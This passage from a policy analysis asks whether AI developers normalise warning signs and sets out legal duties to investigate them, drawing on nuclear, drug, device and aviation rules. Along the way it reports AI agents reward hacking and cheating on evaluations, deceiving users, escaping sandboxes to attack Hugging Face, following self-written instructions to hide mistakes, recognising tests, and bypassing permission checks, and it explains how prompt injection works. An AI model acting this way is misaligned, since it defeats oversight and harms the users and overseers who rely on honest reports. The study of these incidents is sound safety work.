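All this access depends on the companies' consent. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation the way OpenAI limited the Hugging Face inquiry. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) cites his remark in calling for a regulator that can force companies to hand over evidence. Oversight of AI developers is clearly weaker than oversight of aviation, but that may be because it was never strong, rather than because it has eroded.

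The claim that safety procedures can themselves contribute to the drift is plausible. OpenAI's repair in July followed sound security practice, yet the evaluations resumed before the underlying problem was fixed. But Barkett and colleagues claim less in their discussion of limitations than in their main argument. They write there that "consistency is not proof", and that the evidence fits both normalisation and organisations learning under difficult conditions.

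### Why one episode is not enough

Lemieux and Abouzeid coded 18 incidents from 2026, grouped partly by company. They acknowledge that warnings built up at OpenAI for weeks before anyone understood them. But they argue that one episode per organisation cannot show that a developer repeatedly accepted warnings, and that no available record of decisions is long enough to test for this.

The OpenAI episode contains at least two decisions to continue, the advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July, but these are not strong evidence of normalisation. Different people made the two decisions, and the leaders in July did not know about the earlier advice, so they could not treat it as a precedent. NASA's engineers, by contrast, compared new erosion with erosion they had already approved.

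Lemieux and Abouzeid also acknowledge that their sample contains only departures that somebody noticed and disclosed. It has no cases in which a company saw a similar warning and stopped in time to avoid an incident. Omitting those cases could make developers look more careless than they are, although omitting undisclosed incidents could just as easily have the opposite effect.

### What would count as evidence

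Vaughan's account of the O-rings suggests four conditions that a case of normalisation should meet:

- the same kind of signal keeps recurring
- it breaches an expectation that the organisation has written down
- people with authority know about it and accept it more than once
- the standard becomes looser without new evidence that the signal is safe

The O-ring case met all four conditions. Without a written expectation, it is hard to distinguish departures from ordinary practice. If nobody with authority knew about the signal, the organisation overlooked it rather than normalised it.

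The last condition distinguishes normalisation from learning. Barkett and colleagues propose testing it on the revision histories of safety frameworks. Revisions should follow new safety information if companies are learning, but should follow competitive events and make the language more permissive if companies are normalising warnings.

The timing of revisions will be hard to interpret because important events are now frequent. If rivals released a major model every three weeks, every revision would fall within 11 days of a release, whatever its cause. Checking whether the developer had any new test result that justified relaxing each rule would be more informative. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause fits the competitive pattern, since its reasons were largely about rivals. OpenAI's tighter rules after July fit the learning pattern. Two revisions at different companies are too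 few to establish a trend, and Barkett and colleagues leave the full comparison to future work.

### Reward hacking

OpenAI's 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face attack calls reward hacking a common problem in training and evaluations. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) used a boat game to show how a badly specified reward could encourage an agent to subvert its environment, and described this as one of the "surprising, counterintuitive" ways in which training with rewards can fail. This change in wording resembles NASA's move from treating erosion as an anomaly to expecting it. But the later wording may simply be accurate, and the 2026 report does not dismiss the problem, since it explains how reward hacking contributed to the attack.

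The best evidence of recurrence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the catalogue behind the report, contains 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. Many involve cheating on a task, and others involve other kinds of overreach or deception.

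| Source | Incidents | How METR chose them |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own capability evaluations | 18 | The most interesting cases in a quick review that found over 100 cheating solutions |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 (13 for Mythos Preview, 7 for Opus 4.7, 1 for Opus 4.6) | A language model searched public documents, and METR kept every incident described in enough detail |
| A blog post by OpenAI | 3 | As above |
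| Companies taking part in the assessment | 2 | The companies shared them anonymously |

METR left out evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the objection that researchers staged the result is weaker here than it was for the blackmail study. In 25 of the incidents the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs.

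The catalogue does not measure how often agents misbehave. Anthropic accounts for half of the incidents largely because it described them in detail, and the higher count for Mythos Preview than for Opus 4.6 may reflect a fuller system card. METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to score severity within each tier, although seven of the incidents came from that model's own system card.

Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports METR's finding that the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on METR's longest tasks. Exploits also seem to be growing more elaborate. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites several sources that observe a rise in the number and complexity of their steps.

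Reward hacking recurs, but there is much less evidence on the other conditions. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised that behavioural problems could block a launch. However, no published framework limits how often a model may cheat, so a cheating rate could rise from 16% to 30% without breaching any written standard.

OpenAI's decisions about the behaviour are also mixed evidence of normalisation. It released GPT-5.6 Sol despite the model's record of cheating in METR's tests, which suggests that it accepted the behaviour. But it later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for overstepping its authorised scope. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe a related fault that OpenAI corrected in the training of GPT-5.6 Sol. When a long task forced the model to summarise its progress for itself, some summaries included instructions to conceal mistakes, and the model often followed them. OpenAI suspected that deceptive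 answers had been earning higher rewards, and changed the grading. However, its monitor had covered only 20% of samples and caught the problem six weeks late.

Barkett and colleagues argue that when a new technology has no established standard, industry practice becomes the baseline, so practices that would look deviant in a mature industry become the standard. This is a serious worry, but it describes a failure to set a limit rather than a gradual loosening of one. A developer could fix it by stating, before a model's final tests, how much cheating by the model would delay its release.

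### Prompt injection

A prompt injection attack hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who argues that companies are normalising this risk. Models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker is involved, yet companies increasingly let untrusted model output trigger consequential actions. Usually nothing goes wrong, and according to Rehberger, companies then relax or skip human oversight because "it worked last time", and mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

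Uneventful use is even weaker evidence of safety for AI agents than it was for the shuttle. If an agent has handled 10,000 emails without trouble and none of them contained an attack, the company has learned nothing about how the agent responds to one. Attackers can also wait until agents have access to something worth stealing, whereas the temperature on a launch day did not depend on what the shuttle was carrying.

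To show that a company has normalised the risk, an investigator would need to find a rule requiring human approval for certain actions, then a series of decisions to relax it. Secure AI Now reports that agents inside AI companies often have permissions comparable to those of human employees, and that METR knows of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of what these agents do. This suggests that approval rules are weak, but it does not establish that they used to be stricter.

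Developers can also keep skipping a check after the reason for skipping it has gone. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe how, at Anthropic, an employee's agent started other agents with old instructions that bypassed permission checks. One of these new agents deleted other jobs, probably by accident. No attacker was involved, but an agent that can bypass permission checks by accident could also do so if an attacker told it to.

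Rehberger describes a convincing mechanism, and it applies to customers as well as developers. Some of them may be accepting the risk deliberately, though. An agent that asks for approval at every step saves its user little work, so a company might understand the risk and accept it for convenience. This would differ from normalisation, in which the company stops seeing the risk as serious.

### Recognition of tests in Anthropic's reports

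Anthropic has reported on evaluation awareness in several successive models, mostly in system cards, so its descriptions of the risk can be compared over time. In 2025, it withheld full results from one test because Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised it as a test too often. In 2026, it called the effects of this awareness on behaviour "modest" for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, although Sonnet 5 voiced more suspicion of being tested than earlier models.

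The signal recurred and grew stronger, while Anthropic's response went from withholding a result to describing the effect as modest. This resembles normalisation, but between the first report and the second, Anthropic ran an experiment to find out how much the recognition mattered. NASA lacked this kind of evidence when it accepted the erosion. The three reports also cover different questions, because recognition can ruin one test while having little effect on a model's overall behaviour.

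The weak point is Anthropic's description of the effect as "modest". The company compared Sonnet 5 with earlier models, just as NASA's engineers compared new damage with old. Unless Anthropic decides beforehand how large an effect would make its test results unreliable, it could call a slightly larger effect modest with each new model. A fixed limit would let readers tell whether the effect had stayed small or the company had relaxed its standard.

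### Rival explanations

Developers may have learned, correctly, that some warnings are mostly harmless. METR's finding that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents supports this, because a company can tolerate some cheating if it reliably catches the serious cases. But METR added that someone has to apply the monitoring. OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack, so whatever it had learned about monitored models did not justify continuing those evaluations.

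A deliberate trade-off leaves different evidence from normalisation, because the people making it know they are accepting a drawback. Anthropic's choice of the more usable version of Mythos 5, despite its slightly worse alignment results, is a partial example. Anthropic considered the evidence and judged the difference too small to matter, and one such choice does not amount to a standard loosening over time.

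Companies may also lack the staff or computing power to follow up every signal. Lemieux and Abouzeid quote OpenAI as saying that a review of its "petabytes of agent activity logs" would take months. If a shortage is the cause, unread cases will pile up, but staff will treat a case as seriously as before once they read it. OpenAI could test this by adding reviewers. A shortage would be the better explanation if the new reviewers cleared the backlog and escalated many of the cases, while normalisation would look more likely if they approved the same cases as routine.

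Novelty is a good explanation for early mistakes, but it becomes less persuasive each time they recur. In May 2026, OpenAI's staff had no category for agents that cooperated to cheat, so they may not have understood what they were seeing. By September, OpenAI had that category and a rule for pausing, but staff were still slow to stop the run in which an agent escaped. Confusion about a new automatic control may explain part of that delay.

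### What counts against the thesis

Developers have disclosed many of these problems themselves. Of the 24 incidents that METR took from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and in September Anthropic revised its account of its own incidents in a way that made its models look worse. These disclosures are good evidence against deliberate concealment but weaker evidence against normalisation, because NASA also recorded its seal damage openly and still approved the flights.

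OpenAI's pauses in training, in August and again in September, are stronger evidence against normalisation. A company that regarded sandbox escapes as routine would be unlikely to stop its most expensive work because of one. But NASA also grounded the shuttle for months over some faults while it went on accepting others. The pauses therefore suggest that OpenAI has not normalised escapes onto the internet, but they are weak evidence about how it treats ordinary cheating on tasks, which rarely leads to any work being stopped.

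Many employees are also openly worried. More than 1,100 people at frontier AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. By contrast, NASA had seen no comparable series of internal warnings about its foam problem before Columbia's last flight. But the letter concerned the general pace of development, and people can worry about the industry's future while approving a familiar fault in the model they are testing.

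Barkett and colleagues concede that the AI safety community is much more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing was, but argue that awareness does not prevent normalisation if the structures that produce it remain. They admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

### The records that would settle it

Public evidence is too limited to show that any AI developer has normalised a particular warning, and the companies hold most of the documents that could show whether one has.

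| Record | Question it would answer | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Every flagged case of one behaviour, with its date, severity rating and response | Do staff rate the same behaviour less severely than they used to? | Developers |
| Papers and minutes from launch reviews | Did managers know about the behaviour, and why did they accept it? | Developers' executives and safety committees |
| Drafts of safety frameworks, with the reasons for each change | Did new evidence justify a weaker rule? | Developers; the public sees only the final versions |
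| Rates of the behaviour during training | Was the problem growing when staff accepted it? | Developers |
| Incidents that companies reported in confidence | Are the published cases typical? | The companies, METR and some public authorities |

Some of these records may become available. OpenAI is separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents in training, which will require it to collect many of the same facts. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control during testing, so the state may already have some of these records. METR proposes analysing each developer's internal incidents and checking whether training could be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. That check matters because a fall in flagged cases could mean that the developer has fixed its models, that its staff have stopped flagging the behaviour, or that the models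 have learned to hide it.

An outside reviewer with a full list of cases could test whether a developer's standard had changed. Suppose the developer rated 60% of its cases as serious in one year and 20% in the next. The reviewer could remove the dates and original ratings, shuffle the cases and have a new panel rate them all. If the panel also found far fewer serious cases in the second year, the behaviour had probably become milder. If it rated about 60% as serious in both years, the developer's standard had loosened, and the reviewer could check the minutes for any evidence that justified the change.

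## The case for a duty to investigate, and such duties in other industries

A duty to investigate is an obligation to find out what a warning signal means. If an outside reviewer established that a developer had begun to accept a familiar fault without investigating it, whether the developer had done anything wrong would depend on whether it owed somebody an investigation. The duties to report, warn and stop often depend on the duty to investigate, because a company that has not worked out what a signal means may not know whom to warn.

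### The argument

The case for the duty has three premises:

- Anyone who creates a risk to other people must take reasonable care to find out how large it is.
- Some of the evidence about the risk from an AI model is available only to its developer.
- Reasonable care includes following up evidence of danger when the cost is small compared with the expected harm.

Together they imply that a developer must investigate a warning signal whenever the burden of investigating is small compared with the expected harm, so the duty doesn't cover every odd result.

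Negligence law already requires people to find out about some of the risks they create. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 US case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver, which would have let the crew hear a storm warning. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court found that the owner had breached the duty of care by not providing one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost.

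The tugboat case also shows that common practice is no defence. Even if no AI developer investigated false reports by its coding agents, a court could decide that a reasonable developer would have. Kierans and colleagues argue that many AI companies already appear to be in breach, because voluntary US government guidance suggests having a plan to halt unacceptably risky development and they lack one. That claim is too strong, because a breach normally leads to liability only if it causes harm, and their evidence predates the pauses of 2026.

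One objection to a duty to investigate is that we don't usually blame people for harm they could not foresee. The philosopher Holly Smith discussed a doctor who harms a baby with a treatment that a recent journal article had shown to be dangerous. The doctor meant well and did not know about the danger, but could have read the article. If we blame the doctor, we do so for the earlier decision not to read it. Similarly, a developer that launches a coding agent without knowing why it lied about its tests may be at fault for not investigating.

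Nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if their own security was inadequate. Kierans and colleagues cite this rule in response to another objection developers might raise, that criminals who misuse a model create the risk, not the company that built it. The precedent supports their response, but the nuclear industry has its own liability laws, so a court need not extend the rule to AI.

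Developers clearly control the evidence in training records, internal transcripts and unreleased models. They have less control over evidence about released models, which METR, government institutes and academics can test themselves. But these outsiders still can't search the training data, where Anthropic found some of its best leads. Since a developer is the right party to investigate because it controls the evidence, it could meet part of its duty by giving that evidence to qualified outsiders.

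### How much investigation is enough

If a duty to investigate required a complete explanation, no developer could fulfil it, because an investigation has no natural end. Anthropic, for example, found no single root cause of its models' attacks, and its researchers could have kept running experiments for years.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) avoids this problem by asking firms a narrower question. Part 21 of its rules (eCFR, *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*) covers parts and services that depart from their specification. The firm must evaluate whether the departure could create a substantial safety hazard, which it can often do without explaining how the fault arose. It has 60 days to do this, and if it needs longer, it must send an interim report stating when it will finish.

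Such evaluations do end. The NRC's public list of reports includes an interim report, dated 10 September 2021, from Flowserve, a maker of pumps and valves, about an O-ring at the D.C. Cook nuclear plant. Flowserve closed the evaluation a month later. Another plant, Arkansas Nuclear One, retracted an interim report. An AI developer could likewise stop investigating once further work was unlikely to change what it would do about the model.

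False alarms make the duty to investigate expensive if developers treat every signal the same way. Suppose a developer sees 1,000 odd results a year, ten of which point to serious flaws. Investigating each one fully at $300,000 would cost $300 million. If staff instead spend $2,000 on a first look at each result and fully investigate only the 50 that still seem worrying, the total is $17 million. But the first look might miss one of the ten real flaws. The cheaper method is reasonable only if that flaw would do less harm than the $283 million saved. A proportionate duty can therefore require a great deal of investigation when the possible harm is catastrophic.

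The actual work required varies widely. An old NRC estimate put the average burden of a Part 21 response at 66 hours, less than two weeks' work for one person. The outside inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face took far more work.

Hindsight makes it hard to judge fairly whether someone should have investigated. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, participants considered whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Three-quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precautions. Most of those who knew the flood had happened found the city negligent for reaching the same conclusion.

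A regulator can reduce this effect by judging the investigation instead of its conclusion. Firms must keep their Part 21 evaluations for at least five years, so an inspector can read what the engineers knew when they decided. A firm that evaluated a fault competently would then meet its duty even if its conclusion was wrong. Hindsight also does not make all signals look alike, as the contrast between OpenAI's stray file of 20 April and its alert of 27 June showed.

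### Why a company might prefer not to know

Learning of a danger can worsen a company's legal position. The company may then have to warn its customers, and its internal report may become evidence against it. Many US states also allow punitive damages against a company that consciously disregarded a danger. Companies therefore have the strongest incentive to avoid learning of a flaw when it would be expensive to fix.

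Suppose a signal indicates a 10% chance that a product has a flaw that would cost $30 million to fix. If the flaw stays in the product, the company expects to pay $20 million in damages if it did not know about it and $100 million if it did. An investigation costs $300,000 and would certainly find the flaw if there is one.

| Company's choice | Expected cost if ignorance is an excuse | Expected cost if courts treat ignorance as knowledge |
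|---|---|---|
| Ignore the signal | $2 million | $10 million |
| Investigate, and fix any flaw | $3.3 million | $3.3 million |

A company that cared only about money would ignore a warning sign if ignorance were a legal excuse, and would otherwise investigate it. Courts can remove that excuse through the doctrine of constructive knowledge, which treats people as knowing what they would have learned by taking reasonable care. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 asbestos case, a US appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. It also required them to test their products, and to do more research when the danger was greater.

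Wilful blindness is a narrower doctrine. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that it requires a defendant to believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Global-Tech's subsidiary had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. A manager who suspects that a coding agent lies and orders staff not to open its logs might meet this test. A company that never paid for monitoring probably would not, so constructive knowledge is more useful against ordinary neglect.

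Constructive knowledge works only if someone can later prove that the company had a warning sign to follow up. In the example, investigating costs the company less than not investigating if this can be proved in court in more than about 16% of cases. A company might push that share below 16% by keeping few logs, which is a good reason for the law to require records as well as investigations.

Lawmakers can also make it less risky to investigate. US federal courts generally don't allow a plaintiff to use a later repair as proof of negligence. Under the drug-trial rule in eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, a company that reports a possible side effect doesn't have to admit that its drug caused it.

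Kierans and colleagues argue that good documentation already lowers liability, citing research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that records of careful governance can reduce a firm's exposure. This should persuade companies that expect their records to look good, but they aren't the ones most tempted to avoid investigating. The paper also cites a study of Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance, so a company can follow every written procedure and still avoid the most important questions.

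### A duty owed to users

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) proposes a fiduciary duty that a developer could breach without harming anyone, whereas a negligence claim normally requires a victim. A fiduciary is someone who has undertaken to act in another person's interests and has discretion over those interests, as a trustee does. Lange argues that the developer of an AI assistant can become a fiduciary to regular users because it controls features that affect their welfare, they can't protect themselves from its choices, and they come to rely on it over time.

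These features are not enough unless the developer has also undertaken to act for the users. Lange finds that undertaking in the product's design, because an assistant built for advice or companionship presents itself as being on the user's side. He argues that this design can count as an undertaking even if the terms of service disclaim one.

Fiduciaries owe a duty of care, which Lange takes to include acquiring the knowledge they need to exercise good judgement. A developer breaches this duty if it could detect harm building up among its users but does not, even if it could not have prevented the harm. For example, a user may slip into delusion over several weeks of conversation. No single exchange looks alarming to the user, but the developer could see the pattern across many conversations.

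Lange limits the duty to what is reasonable, but he would not let the developer alone decide what that is. A developer that calls monitoring infeasible should have to show its training data, monitoring tools and cost estimates to independent reviewers who are free to publish. He would let a developer limit its monitoring to protect users' privacy, but not to avoid learning about harm. Both motives could produce the same design, so a reviewer would have to rely on records of the developer's reasons. Lange concedes that the monitoring itself gives developers more power over users.

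Lange's argument depends on reliance, so it covers only part of what safety evaluations address. It fits the GPT-4o update well, because many regular users relied on that model and expert testers had sensed something wrong. But a model that only researchers use has no customers who rely on it, and Hugging Face did not rely on the research model that attacked it. Lange also leaves open whether any fiduciary duty applies to models that people run on their own computers. The argument from creating a risk also covers people who don't rely on the model, so it is a better basis for a general duty, while Lange's adds a stricter duty towards regular users.

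Critics of earlier proposals to treat online platforms as fiduciaries objected that such companies have a built-in conflict of interest, and that calling them fiduciaries might displace stronger regulation. In reply, Lange limits his proposal to long-term assistants and presents it as an addition to regulation. The conflict remains, since a company may profit from the same habits that harm its users. He accepts that if a developer can neither remove this conflict nor insulate its decisions from it, the developer must stop the conflicted activity.

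### Directors and red flags

Company directors already have a limited legal duty to respond to warnings. Delaware courts have developed this duty since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Directors owe the duty to the company, and shareholders can sue on the company's behalf to enforce it, but an outsider harmed by a model cannot.

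Caremark was a healthcare company that had to pay about $250 million over allegedly illegal payments to doctors. The court said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about such problems. It also called the shareholders' claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. In 2006, the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors breach the duty if they set up no reporting system, or if they consciously ignore the one they have or its warnings. Shareholders must show bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job.

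*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose from contamination at the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, which led to three deaths. Managers had received reports of contamination, but nothing in the minutes indicated that the board had heard about them. The board had no food-safety committee and no regular procedure for discussing the subject. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

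The 2021 Boeing decision concerned the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety. They also alleged that the directors treated the first crash, in October 2018, as a public-relations problem and did not properly ask whether the aircraft was safe to fly. The court let both claims against the directors proceed, and the parties later settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

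In both cases, the courts were deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, so they assumed the shareholders' allegations were true. Neither case ended in a finding that the directors had breached their duty. Plaintiffs often fail at this early stage. In 2022, a Delaware court dismissed a claim that the directors of SolarWinds, a software company, had neglected cybersecurity before a major hack. The shareholders had not alleged that the company broke any law, and poor reporting to the board did not amount to bad faith. In 2023, a court extended the duty to senior managers at McDonald's, but it later dismissed the claim against the directors because they had responded to the red flags.

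An AI company's board could probably satisfy this duty by having a safety committee, hearing regularly about serious evaluation results and making a genuine response, even if the response was poor. If a warning never reaches the directors despite a reasonable reporting system, as seems to have happened at OpenAI before July 2026, they are unlikely to be liable. After the attack on Hugging Face, however, a board that showed no interest in later escapes would be much closer to the position of Boeing's directors.

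### Nuclear plants, drug trials and medical devices

Regulators in other industries don't have to prove bad faith before they can require an investigation. The table summarises four US rules.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Required analysis | Record | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear defects (10 CFR Part 21) | A departure from specification, or a breach of a rule, that might affect safety | 60 days, or an interim report | Whether it could create a substantial safety hazard | The evaluation, for at least five years | Inspections, civil penalties, criminal penalties for wilful breaches |
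| Nuclear quality (10 CFR Part 50, Appendix B, Criterion XVI) | Any condition adverse to quality, such as a malfunction or defective part | Promptly | For significant conditions, the cause and how to prevent a repeat | Condition, cause and correction, with a report to management | Inspections, violation notices, civil penalties |
| Drug trials (21 CFR 312.32) | Any safety information the company receives | Investigate promptly; report serious risks within 15 days, or 7 days for some deaths and life-threatening reactions | Whether evidence points to the drug, and what earlier similar reports add | Generally until two years after approval or the end of testing | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can halt the trial |
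| Medical devices (21 CFR Parts 820 and 803) | A failure to meet requirements; a reportable injury or malfunction | Correct without undue delay; report within 30 days, or 5 working days in urgent cases | Cause, need for action and whether the correction worked | For the device's lifetime, and at least two years | Inspections, warning letters, seizures, court orders |

Part 21 makes it difficult for executives to ignore a problem. After a firm finds a reportable defect, it must tell a director or responsible officer within five working days, and that person must make sure the NRC is notified within two days. A director who knowingly fails to do so can face a personal civil penalty. A supplier that can't evaluate a fault must tell its customers within five working days so that they can evaluate it. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-76* (1991) announced the revision that set the time limit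 for passing on this information.

The weak point of Part 21 is that the 60 days begin when the firm completes the document that first identifies the fault (eCFR), so a firm that is slow to write it down gains time. Drug companies have less room to delay in the most serious cases, because the seven-day limit runs from when they first receive the information. The 15-day limit for other serious risks starts only when the company decides that a risk qualifies.

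Criterion XVI covers more faults than Part 21 but requires less work on most of them. A plant must correct all conditions adverse to quality but must determine the cause of only the significant ones. The NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance* confirms that these quality rules apply to activities affecting safety-related equipment, so a fault that does not affect such equipment does not require a root-cause analysis.

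Drug companies must investigate all safety information but report much less of it. They report an event as a suspected side effect only if evidence suggests that the drug caused it. One case may be enough if the condition is rare and known to result from drugs, while a common condition must occur more often in treated patients than in a comparison group. In its *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2010), the FDA aimed to receive "relevant and useful" information. The Frontier Model Forum's worry that broad reporting would bury important cases is thus a reason to limit what companies report, but not what they investigate.

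On 2 February 2026, the FDA replaced its own corrective-action requirements for medical devices with those of an international standard, ISO 13485. A manufacturer must find the cause of a failure, act in proportion to its effects, check that the correction does not make the device less safe, and review whether the correction worked. If the manufacturer decides not to investigate a complaint, it must record why. A separate FDA rule, Part 803, requires it to investigate each reportable event and evaluate the cause.

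Trials of new medical devices are closer to the testing of an unreleased AI model. The FDA's *Guidance for Clinical Investigators, Sponsors, and IRBs* tells companies to evaluate an unanticipated harmful effect immediately. If the company finds an unreasonable risk, federal rules require it to end the affected part of the trial within five working days of that finding and within 15 working days of first learning about the effect. Most of the other duties don't link investigating to stopping in this way.

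These duties also depend on regulators with the staff and political support to enforce them. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, the NRC issued 71 escalated enforcement actions in 2025 and 73 in 2024, though these counts cover all its rules. In July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed letting plants choose a different quality assurance framework, which could replace Criterion XVI for plants that chose it. The proposal had apparently not taken effect by late October, when the agency called another rule its first major reactor change under the same reform order. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that the agency has also lost many of its most experienced staff. But the 60-day duty has remained in place so far, and the NRC's new licensing rules, Part 53, include the same deadline, according to eCFR.

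### Accident boards and protected reports in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for telling other airlines.

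The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, was partly a response to this failure. Pilots, controllers and others send confidential reports of mistakes and hazards to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. NASA does not regulate airlines, so people can report to it without telling the agency that might punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

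The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents independently of the regulator. It can subpoena evidence, and although manufacturers and airlines supply experts, the Board runs the inquiry and decides on the probable cause. It can recommend changes but not order them. US law separates the Board's investigations from decisions about liability by barring people from using its final report in a lawsuit for damages, though they can use its investigators' factual findings.

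### What would carry over to AI evaluations

The duty to compare each new case with earlier ones would transfer well to AI. Drug companies must analyse a suspected side effect against similar earlier reports and report any clinically important increase in its rate. A developer could do the same when a model cheats or makes false reports, which would make it harder to judge each signal alone. The analysis is often easier for AI, since a developer can rerun a model hundreds of times under different conditions, while a drug company cannot repeat a patient's reaction at will.

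The nuclear trigger would be harder to apply to AI. Engineers can identify a deviation because the part has a written specification, but developers have no comparable specification for much of what a model does. They could instead adapt the drug rule, under which a side effect counts as unexpected unless the company's brochure for investigators lists it at the observed severity and in enough detail. It still counts as unexpected if the brochure says only that similar drugs cause it. Before testing a model, a developer could list the faults it expects, with their rates and severity, and then investigate anything outside the list. Under the same rule, it could not dismiss a new case of cheating on the grounds that all models cheat.

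Deadlines would have to be shorter than in the nuclear industry. OpenAI staff saw agents using the internet, which was forbidden, on about 26 May 2026. A 60-day evaluation would have been due on 25 July, 12 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, while a seven-day deadline would have fallen on 2 June. Seven days is too short to find a root cause, but long enough to establish that agents were breaking out of their sandboxes and that someone had to decide whether to continue the runs.

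A strict requirement to find the cause and prevent any repeat would be unrealistic for many AI faults, because researchers often cannot trace a model's behaviour to one source. Requiring a check on whether the correction worked, as the device rules do, is more practical. A developer that could not find the cause would have to record what it had ruled out, then test the corrected model on new cases.

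Regulators can enforce the nuclear and medical duties partly because companies need permission to operate a plant or test a drug on people. Developers generally don't need permission to train a model, so regulators would need another way to enforce a duty to investigate, such as fines.

An accident board could examine an event like the attack on Hugging Face, but most worrying evaluation results cause no visible damage and harm no one outside the developer. The board would therefore need a legal right to receive reports of these results, a definition of which ones to report, and access to the models and training records.

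Protected reporting could help an evaluator whose concern has stalled inside the company, but anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation. Airlines fly the same types of aircraft on the same routes, so NASA can remove a pilot's name from a safety report and still publish a useful account. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a description of an unusual fault could easily identify the model, the company and even the team. An AI reporting system would therefore have to rely less on anonymity and more on legal protection against dismissal and other retaliation.

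## What the law requires of AI developers

Most laws on advanced AI require developers to report serious harm, but few require them to investigate warning signs. A safety evaluation should reveal a danger before it hurts anyone, but under most of these laws the duty to report begins only after the harm has happened.

As of November 2026, two of the laws in this table, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, apply to developers of the most advanced models.

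| Law | Status | Developers covered | Trigger | Duty | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Document and report it; separately, assess and reduce risks | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Articles 20 and 73 | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | A risk to health, safety or rights, or a serious incident | Investigate the cause, correct it and report | Investigate at once; report within 15 days, or sooner in grave cases | The same, for breaches of Article 20 |
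| California, SB 53 | In force | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | A critical safety incident | Report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | The same, if the model has a link to New York | The same | Report | 72 hours, or 24 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Reporting from 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | The same | The same | Report; yearly outside audit | 72 hours, or 24 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

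The state fines apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report incidents, but these laws set no fine for failing to do so. For a large developer, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of its revenue for that year.

### The European Union

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The duties in *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers for breaching them since 2 August 2026.

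A provider must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A bad evaluation result is not itself a serious incident, because the Act counts only incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

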